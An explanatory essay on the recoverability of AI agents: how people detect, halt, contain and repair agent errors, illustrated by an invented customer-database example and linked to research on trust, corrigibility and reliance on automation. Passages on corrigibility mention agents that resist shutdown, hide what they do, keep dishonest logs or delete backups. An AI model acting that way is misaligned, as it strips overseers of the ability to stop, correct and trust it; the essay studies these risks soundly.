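# Recoverability as a Separate Component of Trust in AI Agents

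## What does it mean for an AI agent to be recoverable?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Its recoverability is how quickly and reliably people can notice when it misbehaves, stop or redirect it, and fix what it did wrong. Recoverability is separate from competence and good intentions, which people usually ask about before handing work to an agent.

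Suppose two agents make the same mistakes at the same rate, and neither pursues anything its owner would object to. A supervisor can stop one within seconds and reverse every change it has made since the morning. The other keeps running for an hour after someone tries to stop it, and its changes are permanent. The usual models of trust do not settle whether both should have the same authority over a company's customer database, because these models concentrate on the qualities of the trusted party. The difference may lie outside the agents, for example in whether the company using the agent keeps backups.

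### Agents and delegation

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it can use tools to take actions instead of only describing them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, draws this distinction and lists code, file systems, browsers and outside services among the tools. When a chatbot proposes a wrong command, a person has a chance to catch it before it runs, but an agent runs the command itself. The article also orders such systems by autonomy. Some only propose actions for a human to approve, some act on well-defined subtasks and hand control back when they meet the unexpected, and some run continuously with a human override as the only check.

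Delegation means giving an agent tasks and the authority to act on them without approval of each step. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents take instructions in ordinary language, often vague and incomplete, which gives them wide discretion over how to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that delegating well involves passing on responsibility and accountability as well as authority, with clear roles and limits. Responsibility is difficult to pass on, because a shop's customers will still complain to the shop about work it has given to an agent.

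*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents, treats autonomy as the amount of work an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. The study notes that principals often face a crude choice between approving every step and reading a report when the whole task is over. The longer an agent works without human involvement, the more there is to put right if it has misbehaved. Misbehaviour here means any action the principal would not have authorized, whether it comes from error, misunderstanding or a goal of the agent's own. The cause matters a great deal for preventing a repeat, but less for repairing the damage, such as restoring a deleted file.

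### Five steps of recovery

Recovery takes five steps. A person or monitoring program has to detect the misbehaviour, decide what to do about it, halt or redirect the agent, contain the effects that are still spreading, and repair the damage. *Evaluation module for recoverability* (2010), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, divides the recovery of ordinary information systems in a similar way. Testers inject disturbances into a system and score how well it detects, analyses and resolves each one without human help. Wang and colleagues found a similar division in incident records. In some incidents, nobody noticed the error in time. In others, people saw it but had no chance to stop it, tried to stop it and failed, or could not repair the result.

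In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer records. The shop doesn't tell the agent how to distinguish duplicates from relatives, and at 9:00 the agent starts merging people who share a surname and a home address. When it merges a son's account into his mother's, his phone number, e-mail address and saved delivery address are lost. The agent makes 40 wrong merges a minute.

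The problem goes undetected for 50 minutes. The agent's log shows a long run of successful edits, as it would if nothing were wrong. The first sign of trouble is a call from the son, whose order confirmation has gone to his mother.

The decision takes another 15 minutes. The clerk who answered the phone has no authority to stop the agent and must find the operations manager, who opens a few dozen records to check that the case is not a one-off. She could redirect the agent, changing what it does without stopping it, by telling it to leave relatives alone. But she does not know what else it has got wrong, so she decides to halt it.

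Halting an agent means ending all its activity, including work it has started elsewhere. In this case, that takes five minutes. The stop command ends the main program almost at once, but a batch job the agent started on a second server earlier that morning keeps merging until an engineer finds it.

Containment takes 20 minutes, from 10:10 to 10:30. The agent has stopped, but the shipping and billing systems copy the customer database every few minutes, and the warehouse is printing labels from the copies. The engineer pauses the copying, withdraws the agent's access and asks the warehouse to hold its parcels. None of this corrects the shop's records, which have the same errors at 10:30 as they had at 10:10. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates containment, which stops an ongoing effect, from repair, which changes the state that later tasks will use.

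Repair takes four and a half hours. The shop could load a full copy of the database from 8:55 in ten minutes, but that would erase every order and change of address that customers and staff have entered since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, describe the same problem with a single file, where restoring the saved version erases a colleague's later work. Full restoration returns the affected state to what it was without losing later legitimate work, so the engineers go through the log and undo the merges one at a time. Twelve parcels have already left for the wrong addresses, so the shop sends replacements at its own expense. This is compensation, a new action that makes up for an effect nobody can reverse. The engineers may also have missed a few records, and customers are the most likely to notice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a customer should not need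 access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

The recovery time, from the start of the misbehaviour to the end of recovery, is six hours (with containment counted as the opening part of repair). The stop command, which is probably what most people picture when they ask whether an agent is under control, accounts for five minutes of it. The number of damaged records depends on the steps up to and including the halt:

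wrong merges = 40 per minute × (50 + 15 + 5) minutes = 2,800

An instant halt would have spared 200 records, while noticing the problem after five minutes instead of 50 would have spared 1,800. These proportions are specific to this example. If a single command wipes the whole table, the damage is complete before anyone can react, and recovery depends entirely on repair.

Measuring how long each step takes is also not enough, because a step that normally takes five minutes may on some days not work at all. For halting, the relevant measure is the stop failure rate, the share of needed stops that do not take effect in time. Safety engineers call this the probability of failure on demand.

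### Reliability, corrigibility and reversibility

Reliability concerns how rarely things go wrong, while recoverability concerns what happens after they do. Software engineers have long distinguished the two. The older quality standard ISO/IEC 9126-1, as reproduced by the software-measurement firm Squoring, uses "maturity" for how often a product fails and "recoverability" for how long it then stays down. A more reliable agent can cause more trouble overall if it takes longer to recover. Suppose one agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and needs six hours of recovery each time, while another misbehaves once in 100 tasks and needs ten minutes. Over 1,000 tasks, the first causes 360 minutes of trouble and the second causes 100. This comparison assumes that every minute of trouble is equally bad, which will often be false.

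Downtime also describes agent failures poorly, because a misbehaving agent may keep running and be very effective at doing the wrong thing. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, the current ISO/IEC 25010 definition of recoverability covers recovering the affected data and re-establishing the desired state after an interruption or failure. It does not cover stopping a system that is still running. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) introduces "intervenability" for that, defined as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. A later ISO/IEC specification (2024) puts recoverability under reliability, intervenability under security, and a user's ability to control the system under usability. A buyer who wanted to know how the shop's morning would go would have to check all three categories.

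Corrigibility is a disposition of the agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for a system that tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They expected that agents would not be corrigible by default, because an agent pursuing almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on. Later authors have narrowed the idea. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes requested through designated channels. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concentrates on agents that shut down on request in specified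 circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

An agent with this disposition is easier to halt, so corrigibility contributes to recoverability, but other factors matter too. The shop's agent never resisted anyone, and the morning's delays came mostly from a late phone call and a slow repair. Conversely, an agent inclined to resist shutdown could be quite recoverable if it ran inside a sealed test environment with an outside power switch and no route to anything that mattered. Soares and colleagues, however, thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since a clever enough system might get around its restraints.

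Reversibility is a property of a single action in a particular setting. Tomašev and colleagues list it as a characteristic of a task, and contrast reversible tasks, such as drafting an e-mail or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the e-mail or deleting the database. Waghmare and Sufi assess it separately for each call, given the environment and the actor. In their account, the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the actor already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The same delete command may therefore be reversible on one company's server but not on another's.

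An agent's mistakes can be repaired only as far as its actions can be reversed. But even a fully reversible mistake can do lasting harm if nobody finds it for a month. Reversing a command may also leave its consequences in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a version already released to the public. In the shop's case, undoing the merges did not bring back the twelve parcels.

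### The agent, its tools and its operators

The two agents at the start could be copies of the same model. Wang and colleagues found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model. In the shop, the agent was responsible for the original mistake and a stray batch job. Nearly everything else that made recovery slow or possible came from how the shop had set things up: the clerk without authority, the stop command that reached only one server, the constant copying between systems, and the log that let engineers undo the merges one by one.

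ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) includes this in its definitions. It describes a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI's work and one through which a controller can intervene. Control works only if the controller can see the system's state and the system accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The specification also adopts a definition of a complete system that includes the personnel needed to operate and support it. By that definition, the clerk and the manager are part of the system being assessed. A figure for recovery time therefore means little without a description of the setting. The shop recovered in six hours on a Tuesday, but recovering from the same mistake by the same agent might take thirty on a Saturday night if the one engineer who can read the log is asleep.

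Much of what recovery requires also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. In *Remediation*, an essay on what to do after an agent's error, Vanlightly borrows from databases the practices of logging each operation before it runs, keeping earlier versions of data, and storing backups the agent cannot alter. Without these, it may be impossible to reverse the damage. He also doubts that the agent should do the repairs, because it may still be acting on the false beliefs that led to the error. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) likewise recommends that organizations specify recovery when they deploy an agent, including attribution (working out which component did what) and the revocation of access, across organizational and technical boundaries.

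### A narrower use of the word

Some engineering papers from 2026 use "recoverability" in a narrower sense, to mean the ability to resume interrupted work from a sound point. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. The agent saves an approved version, then an experimental version that fails a required check, and then one of its tools breaks down. Starting over would waste the approved work, and resuming from the latest save would build on the rejected edit. In this sense, a recoverable system resumes from the approved version if the approval still holds and the rules permit a retry. Otherwise, it does not continue automatically.

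In *DART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when rolling back one part of a task still makes sense given what has happened since. After their scheduling assistant proposes meeting times and sends invitations, the times turn out to be based on outdated calendar data. The software can roll back the proposal and try again, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that is no longer valid. When a long task stalls, *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and working environment to an earlier checkpoint, but it restores only the state it controls.

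These techniques can help with repair, but they are meant to get the agent's work finished. An agent could resume its work flawlessly and keep merging the wrong customers. Yang and colleagues deal only with failures that produce an observable signal, such as an error message or a timeout, and the shop's agent produced no such signal.

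## Is the ability to stop an agent part of trusting it or a substitute for trust?

Once the online shop had stopped its agent, engineers could undo most of the damage. That might be a reason to trust the agent, or it might mean the shop never needed to trust it much. Researchers who study organizations have similarly argued for decades about whether a manager who can check and correct an employee trusts that employee more or just needs less trust.

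### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely cited definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee, whom the trustor expects to do something that matters to the trustor. This willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

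In Mayer and colleagues' model, how much a trustor trusts a particular trustee depends on three perceived qualities. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a manager may trust a technical expert with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit, as when a mentor helps a protégé without any reward. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor accepts, so someone who consistently seeks profit at all costs can still lack integrity in the eyes of a trustor who rejects that principle. Trust also depends on the trustor's own propensity, a stable general readiness to trust others, especially before the trustor knows much about the trustee. The model describes trust between people, but Lee and See later adapted the approach to trust in automation.

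Willingness by itself puts nothing at risk. A supervisor takes a risk only on actually handing an important account to an employee. Mayer and colleagues propose that the trustor compares trust with the risk perceived in the situation, and goes ahead if trust is the greater:

hand over the task if trust > perceived risk

Perceived risk here covers possible gains and losses, independent of the trustor's beliefs about this particular trustee. The model has no common scale for the two sides, so the inequality shows how the parts are related but can't be used to calculate an answer.

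By this definition, recoverability lies outside trust. If the shop starts making hourly backups, it has less to lose, which lowers the right-hand side, but its agent becomes no more skilled, benevolent or principled. Mayer and colleagues reason the same way about people. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, which Mayer and colleagues count as cooperation without trust. Someone may also behave predictably only because of strong controls, and others might refuse to be vulnerable to that person if the controls were removed. In discussing measurement, Mayer and colleagues class monitoring as a sign that the trustor is not taking a risk.

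The word "irrespective" still allows trust and control to coexist. A shop with an excellent stop button could be just as willing to be vulnerable as a shop without one. Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* restates the 1995 definition more strictly, as willingness to be vulnerable when the trustee cannot be monitored or controlled. Under that wording, trust covers only what the shop cannot monitor or control, which here would be the 50 minutes when nobody noticed the wrong merges and the twelve parcels that nobody could call back.

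### Does control replace trust?

In a 2007 follow-up to their article, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argued that when a risk exceeds the available trust, controls can lower the risk to a level that trust covers. They also warned that very strict controls leave little risk for anyone to take, and that people then credit good conduct to the controls rather than to the person. The shop would have a similar problem if it made the agent ask for approval before every deletion. After a year without a bad deletion, it would know that the approvals worked, but not what the agent would delete without them.

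Recovery measures may avoid this drawback. Backups and undo logs leave the agent free to act, so its record still shows what it does when nobody intervenes, and the principal can count its mistakes as well as repair them.

Other researchers disagree about whether control and trust trade off at all. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema's *Trust and Control Interrelations* contrasts two views. One treats them as substitutes, so a manager who trusts the staff can spend less on watching them, while one who does not must rely on formal rules. Costa had found some support for this in work teams, where members who trusted each other more monitored each other less. The other view treats trust and control as complements that strengthen each other, because clear rules and measures create a track record that people can use to judge one another. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema found no consistent evidence that trust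 and formal control substitute for each other.

Whether control undermines or builds trust may depend on the type of control. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema cite Das and Teng (2001), who suggested that strict rules undermine trust by taking away people's freedom to decide what works best, while shared goals and norms help build it. Şengün and Wasti confirmed both predictions in supply agreements between pharmacies and drug warehouses in Turkey.

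Falk and Kosfeld tested in the laboratory whether control can backfire in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired players in roles resembling an employer and a worker. The worker began with 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the employer received two points for each one. Before the worker chose, the employer could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, workers gave an average of 17.5 with it imposed and 23.0 when the employer left them free. With a minimum of 5, the averages were 12.2 and 25.1, and with a minimum of 20 they were nearly equal. Employers therefore received fewer points on average when they imposed a low minimum, although it ruled out the smallest gifts. Falk and Kosfeld attributed this to workers feeling mistrusted. When other economists repeated the experiment in a setting with informal agreements, the loss disappeared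 if the minimum bound both players.

This explanation depends on the worker noticing and resenting the control. An offline backup gives an AI agent nothing to notice, so there is little reason to expect the same loss. The effect of a stop button is less clear, because an agent may learn about it and act differently.

Monitoring can also make managers more willing to hand power to their subordinates, an idea Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema credit to Spreitzer and Mishra (1999). *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023), a review of the dispute, discusses a case in which controls helped to create trust. Magnum Photos, a cooperative that licenses its members' pictures, screens newcomers for shared values, defines copyright clearly and limits what members may do on their own. According to Bhardwaj and Sergeeva's case study, these controls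 eased photographers' fears about misuse of their work and led them to trust the cooperative, which has lasted for more than 75 years. People who do not share a group's values may find similar controls excessive.

Lumineau and colleagues urge researchers to look beyond the choice between substitutes and complements. They point to business alliances in which the same mechanisms were substitutes at some stages and complements at others. A good stop mechanism for an AI agent could plausibly work either way. The agent's owner might stop caring whether it deserves trust, or might give it more to do, see it do well and come to trust it more.

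### Trust, reliance and confidence

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) explains how philosophers distinguish trust from reliance and confidence. Relying on someone means acting on a prediction from their past performance, without considering their motives. Trusting someone involves a belief about their motives, values or commitments, which is why they can betray that trust. People can have confidence even when they cannot form such beliefs. For example, a patient who knows nothing about a doctor personally can still count on professional norms, certification and the law.

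In these terms, an owner who lets an agent edit the customer database because there are good backups has confidence in the arrangement but may not trust the agent at all. Some philosophers go further and call trust in a machine a category error, since a machine has no motives or commitments. They would compare the agent to the weather, which Mayer and colleagues use as an example of something a farmer takes a risk on without trusting. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems lack motives and commitments, but argue that the concept of trust still applies because these systems are complex, opaque and autonomous enough to leave users uncertain about what they will do.

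Manzini and colleagues hold that trust in an AI assistant is justified if the assistant is competent and aligned. Competence means that it can do what it is supposed to do, and alignment means that it fits the user's values and interests. Alignment combines what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. Both competence and alignment depend on developers with the skill, motives and commitments to build such an assistant. Stopping and repair are not among these conditions, although Manzini and colleagues mention periodic time-outs, in which users review and authorize an assistant's actions, as one possible check on capable assistants, and discuss ways for users to seek redress under outside governance. On this account, two assistants with the same competence and alignment, and equally good developers, would therefore deserve the same trust even if only one had a working stop button.

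Manzini and colleagues also hold that evidence reduces the need for trust, since a user who can see that an assistant meets a standard does not have to take the developer's word for it. Recoverability reduces that need by making mistakes less harmful. The shop can learn from a test result how likely the agent is to merge the wrong customers. A backup gives no information about that, but the shop can use it to undo a wrong merge.

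### Adding a fourth quality

Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, add a fourth quality, predictability, meaning consistent and regular behaviour. They argue that a decision to trust might fail if any of the four were missing. They examined 14 questionnaires on trust at work and were surprised that predictability was marginal in them. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, later applied the four-part model to machine learning.

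Mayer and colleagues had already argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees will not risk bringing any. To keep their own list of trust factors short, Mayer and colleagues went through other researchers' longer lists and asked whether a failing on each item would lower the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity. If it would, they did not list the item separately. Unreliability, for instance, lowers a person's perceived integrity.

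Recoverability is harder to fit into the three qualities, because a lack of backups does not make an agent look any less able, benevolent or principled. It is also hard to add to the list, because Mayer and colleagues were looking for characteristics of the trustee, and the backups belong to the shop. Their own survey of earlier work does contain a precedent for a broader list, since Dasgupta (1988) counts a credible threat of punishment among the grounds of trust. Dietz and Den Hartog disagree. They see distrust when only the threat of outside sanctions keeps the other party in line, because effectively no risk remains. They do allow that sanctions may constrain the other party so much that someone "feels able to trust by proxy".

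The proposal closest to recoverability comes from *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which relates trust to risk and legal liability. It requires a trustworthy agent to be dependable, controllable and alignable. Dependability and alignability roughly match competence and alignment, so controllability is the added component. The paper links controllability to the agent's data, functions, permissions and behaviour, which have more to do with what an agent may do than with repairing what it has done. It also argues that greater trust reduces the need for measures to contain risk. The framework therefore treats control both as a ground for trust and as something that trust makes less necessary.

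### Where recoverability could fit

One option is to count recoverability as a further component of trustworthiness. The best argument for this is that principals judge trustworthiness to decide whether to hand over work, and that decision depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would be likely to do. Recoverability also depends partly on how the agent behaves. An agent can keep complete logs, choose a reversible action over an irreversible one that would do the same job, end everything it has started when told to stop, and report its own mistakes. Most buyers would call such an agent more trustworthy than one that did none of this.

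The boundary between the agent and its setting is also partly a matter of choice. Singh and Mayer argue that people should judge an AI system together with the organization that uses it. A customer of the shop, for example, trusts the shop as a whole, including its agent and backups.

But if the backups are part of the trustee, they seem to be part of its ability, and no new component is needed. Singh and Mayer place one element of recovery, whether the AI seeks to correct problems once people discover them, under benevolence. The shop's position differs from the customer's because, when the shop decides whether to trust the agent, the backups belong to the trustor and are not a quality of the trustee.

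The 1995 model supports another view, that recoverability lowers the risk of delegating and therefore the amount of trust required. This explains, without a new concept, why a company might give more authority to an agent it can stop in seconds than to an equally good agent it cannot stop for an hour. It also separates how good the agent is from how much it matters if the agent turns out to be bad. A manager who confused the two might conclude that an agent had worked well for a year when its mistakes had simply done little harm.

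This view is weak because some of the risk only moves from the agent to other people and software. The shop now has to trust the backup software, the person who tests it and the one engineer who can read the log. It also has to trust its staff to notice a problem in time, and they took 50 minutes to notice this one. If the manager thinks the stop button has made trust unnecessary, she may overlook how much she is trusting these other people.

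A principal can also leave trust out of the decision and treat recoverability as a property of the setting. Recoverability would then guide only reliance, which is what the principal lets the agent do, however the principal feels about it. Singh and Mayer point out that people rely on things for reasons other than trust, such as having no alternative. The strongest argument for this approach is that an agent can move to a setting where its mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose the shop runs its agent for a year without lasting harm and recommends it to a clinic that keeps no backups. If the shop's backups prevented the harm but its staff credit the agent, the clinic may trust the agent without having the same protection. A clinic that treated recoverability as a property of the setting would check its own backups first.

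However, an agent can change the setting it works in. An agent with broad permissions may start jobs on other servers or delete the backups, so whether the setting stays recoverable depends partly on the agent's own qualities.

Lowering the need for trust differs from guiding reliance when an agent of unknown character runs in a sealed test environment. If delegation always takes some trust, the principal needs less trust there but still needs some. But if reliance can rest on the setting alone, the principal can let the agent run without any opinion of its character.

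### Can recoverability vary on its own?

Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity related but separable, because each can vary independently of the others. Recoverability should count as a separate component of trust only if it can also vary independently of these three.

Recoverability can vary while competence and intent stay fixed, for instance when two companies run copies of the same model but only one keeps backups. Agents of very different competence can also be equally recoverable if they run in a test environment that the operator can discard and rebuild, as long as nothing they do has effects outside it.

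In ordinary use, recoverability is harder to separate from capability. A more capable agent may keep better logs and clean up after itself, which makes repair easier. But it may also work faster, act across more systems, and make more plausible mistakes that people take longer to notice. If the shop's agent had worked twice as fast, it would have made 5,600 wrong merges in the same 70 minutes instead of 2,800, even with the same stop command and backups.

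The agent's intent can matter even more. Engineers who use the agent's own log to repair damage are assuming that the agent recorded its actions honestly. A stop command that the agent has to carry out works only if the agent complies. An agent that resists being stopped raises the stop failure rate when its principal most needs the stop to work.

How separate recoverability is from the other components of trust depends on which measures provide it. An offline backup, an outside power switch or a supplier's own record of past orders works whatever the agent intends, as long as the agent cannot reach it. Self-reports, the agent's own logs and requests that it stop all depend on its competence and good faith. A company may be able to recover very well from an honest agent's errors but hardly at all from the actions of an agent that hides what it is doing, so a single recoverability score for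 both cases would be misleading.

Recoverability also affects how much a principal can learn about an agent's competence and intent. Mayer and colleagues note that people often have to make themselves vulnerable before they have much evidence about a trustee, and that the outcome then changes their view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. If mistakes are easy to undo, a principal can take that first risk with less chance of lasting harm. The shop could let the agent merge a few hundred records, check them all and reverse the bad merges. But Mayer and colleagues caution that judgements of ability may not carry over to dissimilar tasks, so a year of merging customer records well would be weak evidence that the agent could safely issue refunds.

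## How does the chance to override or undo change people's reliance on automation?

People rely more on automation when they can override it, and in some experiments even a very small amount of control was enough. But people who have handed over a task also tend to watch it less closely, and they may be slow or clumsy when taking it back. A shop that gives its agent more work because there is a stop button is relying on someone to notice when to press the button.

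### What trust in automation rests on

Later researchers treat Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, as the foundation of the subject. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

In their account, trust rests on three kinds of information, which they link to Mayer and colleagues' ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. After a month of correct merges, the online shop's agent would have looked excellent on performance. But anyone who knew that its process matched customers by surname and address would have worried that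 it would merge the records of relatives who live together.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too little trust leads people to reject useful machines, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Too much trust leads them to leave a failing machine alone. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew could have taken over at any point, but did not realize that they needed to.

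In Lee and See's model, stopping and repair matter when a person decides whether to rely on the automation, a step after the three bases of trust. Besides trust, that decision depends on perceived risk, workload, the effort of engaging the automation, and the person's confidence in doing the job without it. Backups therefore affect reliance through perceived risk, as they do in Mayer and colleagues' model.

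Skill at taking over can reduce people's reliance on automation. Operators who were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation tended to use manual control. A navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The people best able to take over a task from an agent may therefore be the least willing to delegate it.

Some evidence connects recovery to trust itself. Lee and See report that people can come to trust automation with a systematic fault if they can find a way to control it. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. The shop's staff might be content with an agent that always confuses relatives, because they would know which merges to check.

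Calibration should also cover the recovery measures. A manager may judge the agent's error rate correctly and still overestimate how quickly the stop command works. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, notes that calibrated trust has not always been enough for good performance. The committee calls for research on "directability", the ability to influence what another party does, and its effect on trust, alongside the more familiar topics of transparency and explanation.

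### Small adjustments and large changes in reliance

People often abandon a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a mild form of override would change that. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, and they knew that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

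When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when people could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared much less about how much they had.

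In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it. Being able to intervene seems to have made people more willing to give up that power. Another possible explanation is that people in the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how bad theirs would have been.

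The chance to override the model improved results mainly by getting people to use it. Their adjustments often made the forecasts worse. In the last round of the third experiment, people who chose limited adjustments were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles. Those who chose to adjust freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5.

This is a problem for anyone who wants recoverability to guide delegation. If people's willingness to rely on automation barely depends on how much control they have, a company might extend its agent's authority as readily when its stop command reaches one server as when it reaches all of them. The experiments can't show this, though, because changing a forecast before it counts is different from halting an agent or reversing its actions, and participants could lose nothing worse than a bonus.

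### Sending an e-mail nobody can recall

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked at reactions to an agent that acts. They had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
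|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the e-mail, and their wish to approve the action first was by far the strongest there. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the student being unable to take the message back and someone else seeing it. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without a check. One had told it to send the message but still thought it should have paused for a review. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked before acting.

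The evidence for a general rule about irreversible actions is thin. Only one task, the e-mail, was irreversible. The 20 students all came from one department, did the tasks in the same order, and rated each quality with a single question. The e-mail task also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect poorer work. Because this version of OpenClaw showed no preview, the students were partly rating a design choice that its developers could change.

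The comparison with the coursework check is also imperfect, because the two tasks differ in whether the agent acted. The researchers classed both as irreversible, since a student might hand in the wrong file, but in the coursework task the agent only gave advice and the student still had to submit the file. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these factors, and they claim only that high stakes alone did not produce the reaction to the e-mail.

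The students wanted different amounts of control for different tasks, but people partly carry their judgment of an AI system's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. Each additional 10 points in a person's final estimate of its accuracy on one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. People also revised their estimates at about half the rate that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires.

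Both findings can be true. Someone may assume that an agent good at schedules is also good at e-mails, and still want to read an e-mail before it goes out. If the assumption is wrong, reading the e-mail first is the only protection, because sending it can't be undone.

Repairing the damage may not restore people's willingness to use the agent either. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a human or robotic partner led participants into danger during a simulated military mission. The partner then explained either that it had missed the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants' views of its ability recovered after both explanations, but their views of its benevolence and integrity recovered only when it said it had missed the threat. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. Someone who gets a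 deleted file back may still want to know whether the agent knowingly risked losing it.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people use Claude Code in ordinary work. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and at the time it asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

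Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is roughly what one would expect if being able to redirect an agent made people more comfortable delegating, but the figures do not show that anyone interrupted in time. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others occurred because people already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which would need more correction whatever their method.

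*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating acceptance of AI output as a measure of trust, because time pressure and other circumstances also affect acceptance. The same caution applies to automatic approval, since some people will have switched it on because they trusted the agent and others because they were tired of approving each action.

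The February study also covered 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. This sounds reassuring, but an agent may make a great many calls in one task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, then for a task of 100 calls:

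chance of at least one irreversible action = 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

Real calls are not independent. A customer service agent may send emails all day while a coding agent in a test environment does nothing permanent for weeks, so the average doesn't describe either agent. The average also gives a deleted database the same weight as an unnecessary email.

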